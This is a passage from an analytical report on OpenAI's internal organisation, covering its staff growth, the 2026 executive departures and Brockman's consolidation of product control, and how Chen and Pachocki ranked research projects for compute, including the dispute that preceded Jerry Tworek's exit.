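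OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao's book, and unhappy employees are probably more willing than happy ones to talk to a critical reporter. But other sources support Hao's numbers. Altman counted 375 employees in January 2023, and Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager, counted roughly 700 late that year. OpenAI therefore grew by about 325 people in less than a year, and it must have hired more than that, since some people left.

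Such a limit would fail because a manager who hires someone gets all of that person's work, while the whole company has to do the extra coordination. Altman had been able to overrule most of his staff and launch ChatGPT with one decision, but a hiring limit works only if dozens of managers hold back from hiring every week.

### How many people work there now?

In March 2026 OpenAI had around 4,500 staff and planned to have around 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Futurism. Most of the new jobs would be in product development, engineering, research and sales (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI carried out this plan, at least about 44% of its staff at the end of 2026 would have joined since March.

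Later estimates of OpenAI's headcount conflict. The Information still gave roughly 4,500 in July 2026, but that figure may be out of date. On the same page, it repeated a line from November 2025 that Brockman spent most of his time writing code, though by July he was running OpenAI's products. TrueUp, a technology jobs site, gives 7,000, an estimate from the data firm Workforce.ai. Steady hiring towards 8,000 would have brought OpenAI to about 6,000 by mid-July, so the true figure that summer was most likely between 4,500 and 7,000.

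| Date | Staff | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | about 150 | Morikawa |
| January 2023 | 375 | Altman |
| Late 2023 | about 700 | Morikawa |
| May 2024 | a little over 1,000 | French-Owen |
| Mid-2025 | over 3,000 | French-Owen |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | Financial Times |
| Mid-2026 | 4,500 to 7,000 | The Information, TrueUp |

### ChatGPT as a start-up inside OpenAI

OpenAI's managers tried to keep some of the early lab's informality by setting up the ChatGPT team like a separate small company. In *Inside OpenAI*, Gergely (2023) interviewed Morikawa, who ran about half of the engineering team behind ChatGPT.

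When work on ChatGPT began in the summer of 2022, OpenAI's product group, called Applied, had about 30 engineers in a single team. Its products included an image generator and the API, which lets outside developers use OpenAI's models. All the products shared the same code, computer cluster and software release tools. A few engineers, designers and researchers then took over a room with Brockman and tried out ideas. The group got its own code repository and a new cluster, and everyone worked on site at neighbouring desks.

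Changes to shared code can break other people's products, so the owners of those products reasonably want a say. The ChatGPT group had its own repository and cluster, so it could change nearly anything without consulting them. Morikawa calls this the "fractal startup" approach, and Applied had already used it for the first version of the API in 2020.

The group also included researchers, most of them from the team that fine-tunes models after their main training. Research and Applied were separate organisations within OpenAI, but many user requests concerned both. If users want shorter or more accurate answers, for example, someone has to change the model. In a conventional company, a product manager might have to send such a request up through her own managers and down through the research managers. At ChatGPT, she could ask a researcher in the same group. Researchers could also run their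 own experiments on the live product.

ChatGPT added features almost every month in its first year, and Morikawa gives this arrangement much of the credit. He was a manager describing his own organisation, and the product's sudden popularity would have pressured any team to move quickly. Still, his explanation is plausible, since a small group that depends on few others has fewer people to consult.

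The group always had some hierarchy. In May 2023 Peter Deng joined to lead its engineering, product and design. Morikawa had managed about six people in January 2021 and was responsible for about 65 by late 2023, too many to supervise without other managers under him. Applied as a whole had grown from a handful of people to about 150, roughly a fifth of the company.

The set-up depended on particular people, and Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 Deng had left and Brockman had begun a sabbatical. By 2025 OpenAI kept its code in one giant repository, so the separate code doesn't seem to have lasted either.

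### What one engineer saw

The detail about the repository comes from Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI*, the fullest insider account of how the company worked between May 2024 and mid-2025. French-Owen had co-founded the software company Segment and worked at OpenAI as an engineer, mostly on products. The company was hiring so fast that after a year he had been there longer than 70% of his colleagues.

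When he arrived, he asked about the roadmap for the next quarter and was told "this doesn't exist". By the time he left, there was one. He doesn't explain who wrote it or how strictly teams had to follow it, but having one meant that OpenAI had at least begun to plan work before teams started it.

Much of the work still began because someone wanted to do it. The lead of Codex told French-Owen that researchers were "mini-executives", and if so, a manager can't simply assign them a problem. French-Owen writes that most research happened because somebody made a problem too interesting for a researcher to leave alone. Problems that seemed boring or already solved probably got no attention. He thought that good research managers were in short supply, and that they were extremely valuable because they could connect many separate efforts and bring them together in a larger training run.

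Engineers had similar freedom. OpenAI had no central committee for planning or software design, so the team doing the work usually decided how to do it. Teams moved quickly because they didn't have to consult each other, but they often wrote the same thing more than once, which left the company with more code to maintain. French-Owen saw about half a dozen separate libraries for tasks such as managing queues. The company's automated tests also broke often, and he expected such problems to get worse in any company growing that fast.

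Codex shows that the freedom to start projects could coexist with decisions from above. The three or four rival prototypes began without permission, but OpenAI had already decided in November 2024 to launch a coding agent during 2025. By February, several internal tools were in use. The company then merged two teams in a way French-Owen calls slightly chaotic, and the combined team built the product in seven weeks. It had about 17 people, including eight engineers and four researchers. French-Owen writes that they needed little direction but a decent amount of coordination.

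When the team needed more engineers to meet its launch date, it asked the managers of ChatGPT, and two people arrived the next day. At many companies, the team would have had to wait for the next round of planning. Here the managers on both sides could agree by themselves, so the decision stayed low in the hierarchy, though with managers rather than engineers.

His account suggests this division of decisions in mid-2025:

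| Question | Who settled it |
|---|---|
| Whether to start a prototype | The few people who wanted to build it |
| How to write the software | The team doing the work |
| Whether to lend engineers to another team | The managers of the two teams |
| Whether to launch a coding agent in 2025 | The company, as a goal for the year |
| What to work on each quarter | Partly a roadmap, which was new |

Promotion was changing too. French-Owen found that OpenAI had mostly promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out, even if they were poor at presentations or office politics. He noticed a "slight phase change", which he generally favoured, as the company hired more senior leaders from outside. The outside hiring continued after he left. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists the chief marketing officer of ServiceNow and the head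 of Google Cloud's partner programmes among the new arrivals. Such people bring experience that a research lab lacks, but they start with formal authority, whereas people who rose inside OpenAI usually had real authority first, because colleagues had seen their ideas work.

French-Owen was one engineer who saw one part of a large company for about a year. He warns that there was no single OpenAI experience, and that research, product and sales teams worked on very different timescales. He also worked on a project that succeeded, and people whose Codex prototypes the company didn't choose might be less likely to share his belief that the best ideas tended to win.

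### A second chief executive

As French-Owen was finishing his time at OpenAI, Altman was handing over much of the business. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that Fidji Simo, who headed the grocery delivery company Instacart and had previously led the Facebook app, would become its CEO of Applications. She would report to Altman and run the teams that turned research into products and revenue. OpenAI later changed her title to CEO of AGI Deployment, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026).

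The new post put a level between Altman and the executives who ran products, sales and operations. It also gave one person the right to choose between projects that had until then competed fairly freely. In March 2026 Simo told an all-staff meeting that OpenAI was "actively looking at which areas to deprioritize" and could not let "side quests" distract it. French-Owen, who had left less than a year earlier, had admired the company's wish to compete in dozens of fields at once.

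OpenAI gave up video generation to focus on a single application for coding, chat and web browsing, as Brockman explained in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Three senior people left on the same Friday in April: Bill Peebles, head of the video model Sora; Kevin Weil, head of the science group; and Srinivas Narayanan, technology chief for business products. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* links their departures to the cuts to exploratory projects.

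Cutting projects at OpenAI was a reasonable response to the kind of problem Valve had in the 2010s, when staff chose their own work and started more games than they finished. But it makes the freedom to start a project less valuable, because a small group can still build a prototype but may find six months later that an executive has ended all work in that area.

### One platform under Brockman

When Simo went on medical leave in April 2026, OpenAI divided her job among four people, according to an internal memo described in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. Brockman took over products. Denise Dresser, who was in charge of revenue, split the business and operations with Sarah Friar, the head of finance, and Jason Kwon, who led strategy. Dresser also took on most of the work of chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, who moved to special projects and would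 report directly to Altman. These changes spread power among more executives for a few weeks.

In May the company made Brockman's temporary role permanent, on top of his existing work on infrastructure, according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). Simo, who was still on leave, had worked with him on the changes.

OpenAI also began to merge ChatGPT, Codex and the API into one platform for AI agents. It divided the work into four groups, which Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* lists with their leaders:

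- core product and platform, under Thibault Sottiaux, who had led Codex
- enterprise customers, under Nick Turley, until then the head of ChatGPT
- consumer products, under Ashley Alexander
- infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth, under Vijaye Raji

This largely reversed the approach of 2022. ChatGPT and the API had each started with their own code and team so that each team could work independently. On a shared platform, a change that helps business customers may slow the product down for consumers. If Turley and Alexander disagree about such a change, Brockman is the obvious person to decide.

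With the merger, teams no longer need to write the same software several times, and customers don't have to choose between overlapping products. Separate teams suit a company that doesn't yet know which product will succeed, but by 2026 OpenAI knew much more about that than it had in 2022. The drawback is that many product choices now need agreement between groups, which gets harder to reach as a company grows.

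### The departures of summer 2026

*Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Simo left the job for good in July and Brockman formally took charge of the ChatGPT business. OpenAI put its research and safety teams under one executive the same month, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Lightcap and Dresser also left in August.

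OpenAI had lost 14 senior people in 2026 by late August, according to a Business Insider count updated in TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. The last to leave was Chris Malone, the head of data centres. OpenAI had split its compute and infrastructure staff into three teams in March (Oladimeji, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes*).

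Not all of the exits were forced. Simo and the chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, stepped down because of illness, and Lightcap wanted to start something new. Dresser had no choice. Brockman called her in August, eight months into her job, to tell her that her time at the company was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. Her replacement, Dali Rajic, came from the cybersecurity company Wiz.

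An anonymous source told Axios, for *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, that insiders saw the exits as a long-overdue clearing out of weak leaders, a view that suits the people who stayed. The planned stock-market listing was another likely reason, since companies often change their executives before one. But people who study listings told Hayden Field of The Verge that so many exits in such a short time were unusual and looked bad.

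According to Field's article in The Verge, *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, Brockman ended up controlling all four product groups and running the company day to day, while Altman concentrated on the listing and long-term direction. Field doubts that Brockman planned this. Executives changed jobs and then left, and each time some of their work went to him. For instance, when Lightcap moved, Dresser took over most of his duties, and when Dresser left, Brockman took over some of them.

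Having one person in charge didn't make OpenAI's plans much steadier. Early in 2026 the company was concentrating on coding and business customers. By August, Field reports, its advisers were saying it also had to look different from Anthropic, and it was leaning towards consumer products and hardware again. French-Owen had written a year earlier that OpenAI "changes direction on a dime", and this was still true, although fewer people now chose the direction.

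The change may also have affected people outside the reorganisation. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff had been able to disagree openly until then, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to. CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* that OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust".

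### More layers, or fewer people deciding?

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, argues that the consolidation under Brockman "collapses decision layers". It did, compared with a company in which a chief operating officer, a head of applications and a chief executive might all have to discuss a sales plan. But the chain from product staff to Altman doesn't seem to be shorter than it was in 2025, when a dispute about ChatGPT went from the head of ChatGPT to Simo and then to Altman. In August 2026 it took the same number of steps, from the head of a product group to Brockman and then to Altman.

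Growth has probably added one or two lower layers of management at OpenAI, though the company doesn't publish enough information to count them. If each manager has 20 direct reports, a company of 375 people needs one layer of managers below the chief executive, and a company of 4,500 needs two. With seven direct reports each, the smaller company needs two layers and the larger needs four. One or two extra layers are too few to explain how differently OpenAI made decisions in 2022 and 2026.

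Most of the concentration of power also happened earlier than the 2026 headlines suggest. Simo already had authority over both products and the business. Brockman took over much of that job and kept his work on infrastructure, so he now oversees both the products that use chips and the data centres being built to hold them. He is also a co-founder who resigned in protest within hours of the board dismissing Altman in 2023. Altman presumably trusts him more than he would a recent hire, and is less likely to overrule him.

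Field's list of Brockman's responsibilities does not include research. The evidence that decision-making became more concentrated is therefore much stronger for products than for the choice of research projects, although products and research compete for the same compute.

A single decision-maker for products can quickly settle disputes between the ChatGPT and API teams. But if he misjudges what customers want, the mistake affects every product, and the executives of equal rank who might have argued with him have left.

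His formal authority may also be greater than his real authority. In the earlier example of Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who investigated 30% of proposals left her subordinates to decide 56% of cases. If she divided the same effort among four groups of equal size, she could investigate only 7.5% of proposals, and the groups would effectively decide 74%.

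## Has long-term research kept its place at OpenAI?

OpenAI spent about two and a half times as much on research and development in 2025 as in 2024, and some of that work has goals years away. But research that departs from large language models seems to have become less of a priority, and anyone who needs a lot of chips has to convince Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki. Competition with Google and Anthropic, the need for investors' money and the cost of compute explain that shift better than Microsoft's influence, which was probably small.

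### How do researchers get compute?

Chen is OpenAI's chief research officer. Pachocki is its chief scientist and led the development of GPT-4. When OpenAI appointed him, it credited him with helping to refocus the company on scaling up its models.

Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to a February 2026 Financial Times article that also ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Chen said on the Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that every one to two months, he and Pachocki review a spreadsheet of about 300 research projects, try to understand each one as well as they can, and rank them. They use the ranking to divide up the chips, which also makes the priorities clear to a research staff of about 500. Chen said the hardest part is telling people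 that OpenAI can't fund their project for now.

In a spring 2026 interview transcribed in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki said that OpenAI explicitly budgets a large block of compute for the methods it considers most scalable, even when some of those chips would achieve more elsewhere in the short run. Otherwise, he said, it would be easy to give all the compute to interesting projects and never do the most important work. When he evaluates a method, he asks whether the experiments were rigorous, whether anyone understands why it works, and whether it will still work at a larger scale or is a one-off.

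Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's researchers have 100,000 chips. Chen and Pachocki reserve 60,000 for a few very large projects and give 1,000 each to the next 30. If the remaining 260 or so projects share the last 10,000 equally, each gets about 38. A researcher whose idea needs 200 chips for a fair test is on the list but can't find out whether her idea works. She will have no results to show at the next ranking, so she will probably stay near the bottom.

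Chen and Pachocki divide the compute that research receives, but Altman and his senior executives seem to decide how much goes to research and how much to products. In December 2025, for example, Altman redirected resources from across the company to ChatGPT.

A lab can be this centralised with very few layers, like the invented lab of 400 researchers whose chief executive wrote the project list. If each manager supervised 20 people, one layer of managers would be enough between Chen and the 500 researchers, but two people would still rank every project. With 300 projects for 500 researchers, the average project has fewer than two people, so ranking projects is close to ranking each researcher's work.

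Chen and Pachocki can't know all of these projects well. If they spent a 40-hour week on each ranking, they would have eight minutes per project. They presumably examine the expensive ones closely and rely on what researchers tell them about the rest, which leaves researchers with a good deal of real authority over small experiments. Some researchers also try to get around the process. Chen said people are very creative about making "backroom deals" for chips, which is roughly what Jo Freeman would have predicted.

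### The case that research lost ground

The Financial Times, citing 10 current and former employees, reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several people said that in the preceding months, OpenAI had often refused compute to researchers working on anything else, or had given them too little to validate their ideas. The teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected. One person said OpenAI had also wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but that those who did it always felt like "a second-class citizen".

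Ten people are a small sample, and researchers who were denied chips have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who got them. But Chen had already confirmed part of their story on the podcast, where he said that work outside the core priorities had to be "clearly number two". He and his critics disagree mostly about whether this is harmful.

The article also links three departures to the shift, but only Jerry Tworek's is a clear case of someone losing out on compute for long-term research. The other two involved serious complaints that were not about exploratory research. Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research, reportedly had the "impossible" job of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI's economic research was turning into promotion for the company.

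Altman's "code red" is often cited as further evidence. On December 1, 2025, soon after Google released its Gemini 3 model, he sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Newsday reported that he wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and better at personalisation. In his Core Memory interview, released the same day, Chen said that chasing a lead of a few weeks over a competitor was not a sustainable way to do research.

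However, Altman is known to have delayed only work on AI agents and advertising, and advertising is hardly long-term research. The memo is better evidence that one person could change the company's priorities overnight. A week later, Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, told an audience that a code red was "a way of forcing company focus" and acknowledged that this mattered more after two years of growth in staff and projects (Fortune, 2025).

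Sora is a mixed case too. OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, then announced in March 2026 that it was ending the app and dropping its plans for video in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The company also lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney (PetaPixel, *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment*, 2026). Field writes in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) that the app seemed to have used a massive amount of compute without earning enough to justify it.

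People who wanted to study video lost their main project. But the app that let the public make clips was a product, and its users took up chips that researchers could have used. The team that built the models could feel short of compute while the app was using a great deal of it. It is unclear how many of the freed chips went back to research. According to Inc.'s summary, OpenAI said it couldn't spare chips for distractions while competing with Anthropic for business customers.

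### Why did Jerry Tworek leave?

Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019. He remembers it having about 30 employees then, although the company said in March 2019 that it had about 100. He worked on GPT-4, ChatGPT and the first coding models, belonged to the core group behind the reasoning models o1 and o3, and most recently ran the reasoning team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. In January 2026 he announced he was leaving to pursue "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

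One of these was continual learning, or building models that keep learning from new data without losing what they already know. Current models mostly stop learning after training. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Tworek complains that a model has no good way to update its internal knowledge after a failure, so its users soon lose hope when it gets stuck.

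People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that he asked for more compute and staff, that OpenAI's leaders refused, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's specific scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Wired's sources also said that the company sided with Pachocki, according to Zeff's summary in *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*.

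Pachocki agrees that continual learning is important. When an interviewer mentioned that some people had left OpenAI to work on it, he said he was a little confused by the movement, because continual learning was "really the thing that we're building". He thinks a model already learns whenever it uses the examples and instructions in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. He said this ability was the main reason for the excitement about GPT-3, and that OpenAI has since strengthened it with reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

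Tworek and Pachocki are talking about different kinds of learning. Suppose an AI agent spends a day finding out that a program fails because of a faulty library. In-context learning lets it use that discovery for the rest of the task, but doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A new copy of the model started next week won't have the discovery unless someone puts a note in its prompt. Tworek wants a model that would retain it. Pachocki expects better use of context, more scale and some further ideas to achieve that, or come close enough.

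It is too early to say who is right, and a chief scientist sometimes has to refuse a vice president. But OpenAI's way of allocating compute made this refusal unusually final. If several people had each controlled some of the chips, Tworek could have taken his idea to someone else. Instead, the two people who rank every project had built their careers at OpenAI on scaling language models, and he had to convince both of them to back an idea that depended on scaling being insufficient. Tworek had a lot of real authority over reasoning research, which he had helped to invent, but it didn't help much once he disagreed with someone who had formal authority over the chips.

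### Can an organisation chart limit research?

Tworek explained his decision in Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast interview recorded days after he left. The Decoder's report on the interview, *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, paraphrases him as saying that organisation charts at large labs now determine what research is possible, because teams have defined responsibilities and work in silos. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), a longer summary, adds that he used the phrase "shipping your org chart". The idea resembles Conway's law, familiar to programmers, which holds that an organisation designs systems that mirror its own lines of communication.

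Suppose a lab has one team for the main training of its models, one for reinforcement learning and one for the software that serves models to customers. A model that kept learning while people used it would need changes from all three. Each team has its own deadlines and could reasonably say that the project wasn't its job. In a lab of 30, a researcher could walk over and talk to everyone involved, which is how Tworek remembers early OpenAI, but in a lab of 500 she needs a manager who will move people from all three teams onto the project.

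This fits French-Owen's view that good research managers were valuable because they connected separate efforts. It also suggests that better managers could partly solve Tworek's problem.

Tworek also blamed high pay. He argued that researchers with a lot to lose fear a bad performance review, so they choose projects that will work soon. That could make research more cautious even if Chen and Pachocki approved every risky proposal they saw, because researchers would stop submitting risky proposals. OpenAI has reportedly dropped a holding period for new employees' shares, which might make them a little more willing to take risks, though it probably did so mainly to help with recruitment.

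His criticism applies to the whole industry. He said all the large labs were improving the same transformer technology and selling nearly identical products, so researchers outside the mainstream would struggle to find a place at any of them. If that's right, OpenAI's structure is only part of the explanation. He also praised Anthropic for its focus and for doing so much with less compute and a smaller team. He seems to admire a lab even if it doesn't pursue many directions at once, though he may have been praising Anthropic's products more than its research.

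### Does most of the compute go to research?

Chen rejected the Financial Times account. He said long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of bottom-up projects on questions that went beyond any one product. On the podcast, he had separately said that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the model it eventually releases.

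The claim about exploration is almost certainly true. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2024 from documents that investors had received:

| Use of compute in 2024 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Research and development | $5 billion |
| of which final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion |
| Inference (running models for users) | $1.8 billion |

Final training runs took up about 10% of research and development compute, and would have had to cost five times as much to reach half. The estimate is uncertain because the documents included projections for the last months of the year, and because Epoch AI had to guess that OpenAI spread its $1 billion annual charge for research compute over two years. But neither weakness could plausibly produce a fivefold error.

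But "everything except the final run" is a very broad definition of exploration. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list other uses of that money, including experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that a company never releases. Both a test of a small change to next month's ChatGPT and work on a new theory of learning would count. Denain and Wu found that final runs took only 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Spending more on other work than on final runs therefore seems to be normal, although Chen presented exploration as something that sets OpenAI apart.

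His claim that long-term research gets most of the compute is harder to believe. In Epoch AI's figures for 2024, research and development took about 74% of the total, enough for long-term research to have received most of the compute. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split between research and development and inference at roughly even. If that's correct, nearly all research and development would have to count as long-term for his claim to be true.

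OpenAI's payments to Microsoft fit Chen's claim somewhat better. In 2025 it paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion towards the cost of serving customers, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). Research and development made up 64% of that spending, but long-term work would have to be at least 79% of the research and development portion to reach half of the total. The payments also cover only one supplier. Chen may have meant most of the compute that his own organisation controls, which is much more plausible, or the split may have changed by February 2026.

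Although research and development's share of OpenAI's compute fell, the amount it received appears to have roughly tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later. Applying each year's split to these figures gives research and development the equivalent of about 280,000 chips in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025. These results are rough because the splits cover whole years, while the capacity estimates are for year-end.

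OpenAI's audited accounts show a similar pattern. Ed Zitron obtained them for his newsletter and published the figures in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Together with the figures in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, they give:

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 | 3.5 times |
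| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 times |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.5 | 2.8 times |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 times |
| All costs | 12.48 | 34 | 2.7 times |

Research and development fell from 63% to 56% of costs, while sales and marketing grew fastest. Some of that growth may be spending on computing rather than advertising. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) lowered their estimate of OpenAI's sales and marketing spending in *Can AI companies become profitable?* after removing the compute that serves free users.

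OpenAI spent $6 billion more on research and development than it earned, which suggests that its investors hadn't turned it against research. But in accounts, "research and development" covers salaries and the training of models for sale as well as work that may never pay off. Neither the accounts nor Epoch AI's estimates show how much went to ideas like Tworek's.

### Two bets on reasoning

Chen's best example of long-term research is the reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. He said OpenAI bet on this approach more than two years before the interview. The bet was unpopular because the usual training methods were going well and few people saw a reason to invest in anything else. By 2025 every major lab was building reasoning models.

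This was a success for exploratory research at a company that already had a hit product, but it is limited evidence about OpenAI today. The decision dates from 2023 or earlier, when OpenAI had at most about 700 staff, so it doesn't show whether a similar idea would get chips now. Tworek, who helped make the idea work, has since concluded that he can't do that kind of research there. The idea also built on language models, and a proposal to replace them would have been a much bigger departure.

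The continuing bet on scaling has also had impressive results. Early in 2026 a group of mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists released First Proof, a set of unpublished problems from their everyday work, and allowed about a week to solve them. OpenAI had a model in training at the time, and one of the people in charge of it began giving it the problems by hand. Pachocki recalls that it started solving them. One was in the field of his doctorate, and he says that in about an hour the model came up with ideas he would have been proud to have in a week or two. By October an internal model had produced enough new mathematics for OpenAI to release a batch of manuscripts, though the company soon withdrew three of them.

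Pachocki said mathematics had for years been a "north star" for the reasoning programme, because its problems can be extremely hard and still have answers that people can check. Few ChatGPT users need a research-level proof, so customer demand doesn't easily explain the work. He also said that OpenAI's research priorities had increasingly separated from its short-term product plans, and that most research had been aimed at what would come after the chatbot. The results support him on this, but they don't show that he was right to refuse Tworek, because nobody knows what a serious attempt at continual learning would have produced with the same chips.

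Pachocki's own priorities, however, are becoming more short-term. He said OpenAI was now very focused on making its next models useful in the real world, especially for research. Research managers normally try not to worry too much about a model's immediate quality, but once models do much of the research, a better model this month speeds up all the work that follows. OpenAI's main long-term goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, therefore gives it a reason to concentrate on short-term improvements, though that may not help researchers with unrelated ideas.

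### Can both sides be right?

Chen and his critics can both be right about most of this, because they are measuring different things. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips for research and uses 30% of them outside language models. A few years later it has 40,000 and uses 5% outside language models. Its research compute has quadrupled, but the share outside language models has fallen from 3,000 chips to 2,000. A manager can truthfully say that research has never had so much support, even though the researchers outside language models are also right to say that the company is abandoning them.

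For OpenAI, the evidence comes out roughly like this:

| What might have changed | Best evidence | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on research and development | Audited accounts | Up sharply |
| Its share of compute | Epoch AI's estimates | Down, from about 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025 |
| Long-term work on language models | Reasoning models, First Proof, Pachocki's reserved compute | Strong, and probably growing |
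| Work outside language models | The Financial Times' sources, the end of Sora | Down |
| Freedom to start a small project | Chen's hundreds of bottom-up projects, French-Owen's account | Still considerable |
| Freedom to pursue an expensive idea | The ranking, Tworek's departure | Limited, and probably down |

The evidence for the last few rows is much weaker than for the first two because it is mostly people's accounts of their own experience. Chen's term "bottom-up" describes who proposes a project, whereas the Financial Times' sources were complaining about who approves it.

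OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how many compute requests it approves for language-model research and for other research, and how many approved projects get the amount they asked for. An approval rate alone would be misleading, because a project that needed 200 chips would count as approved even if it got only 38.

Concentrating on one approach can also be sensible, because if Pachocki is right about scaling, spreading the compute over dozens of alternatives would mostly delay results. But it is riskier when other labs make the same choice. A university department that rejects an unusual idea does little harm if ten others might accept it, but very few organisations can give a researcher thousands of chips, and Tworek says nearly all of them are pursuing the same approach.

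### Was it Microsoft?

The fears in 2019 were about Microsoft's money, and Microsoft did want revenue from OpenAI in 2022. But in 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, Tolomia reports, while Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million. OpenAI's payments that year exceeded the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft had invested by early 2023.

Microsoft still benefits as a shareholder when OpenAI's products do well, but as a supplier it gets paid whether OpenAI uses the chips for a chatbot or for an experiment on continual learning, and in 2025 it earned more from the research. It also has less influence as a supplier than it once did, because OpenAI now uses Amazon's cloud and AMD's chips as well. Nobody blames Microsoft in the accounts of the code red, the refused requests and Tworek's dispute. Its main influence was probably earlier and less direct, when it paid for the large models that made everything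 else at OpenAI seem minor by comparison.

Competition explains the timing much better. Altman declared the code red soon after Gemini 3 came out, and OpenAI dropped Sora while trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding. One former employee told the Financial Times that companies wanting the best model every quarter were in a "cut-throat race", which pushes them towards what they already know how to do.

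Investors push both toward and away from long-term research. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion when Altman wrote his memo, according to Fortune (2025), and The Wall Street Journal linked the end of Sora to the planned stock-market listing. The company filed confidentially for that listing at a valuation of $852 billion, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports. That valuation depends on enormous future revenue. Some investors may not care much about research. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued that the company's advantage had shifted from its research to its users' habits.

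Yet investors also pay for the research. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *OpenAI第三季度收入增至100亿美元 运营亏损升至109亿美元* (2026). If it had to cover its costs from revenue, it would have to cut a lot, and the projects furthest from a product would be an obvious place to start. Citing internal documents, Smith (2025) reports in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* that the company expects an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and no meaningful profit until 2030.

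Much of that money will go on compute. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training by the end of the decade. When chips are this expensive, any lab with the same ambitions, even a nonprofit with no customers, would have to rank its projects and turn some researchers down.

Customers and investors probably matter most for how OpenAI divides its compute between research and products, since hundreds of millions of people expect ChatGPT to answer them. Within research, the cost of compute and Pachocki's scientific judgement seem to matter more. Pachocki could have refused Tworek for the same reasons at a lab with no products to sell, although he might have let Tworek try if he'd had a few hundred thousand more chips to allocate.

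## How do other AI labs divide decisions between researchers and managers?

Google and Meta have both taken choices away from their researchers since ChatGPT came out, and managers at each company now direct most of the compute to one family of models. Anthropic never promised its researchers much independence. The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the best-known example of giving researchers more freedom, though most of what outsiders know about it comes from its founder.

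We can compare the labs by who sets the research agenda, who allocates compute, how many people and management layers they have, and who decides what to publish.

### Google Brain's market for chips

Google used to have two AI labs that were run differently. Researchers at Google Brain, which started inside the company in 2011, pursued passion projects with minimal supervision. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, was more top-down, according to a Bloomberg article in The Star, *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026).

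Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

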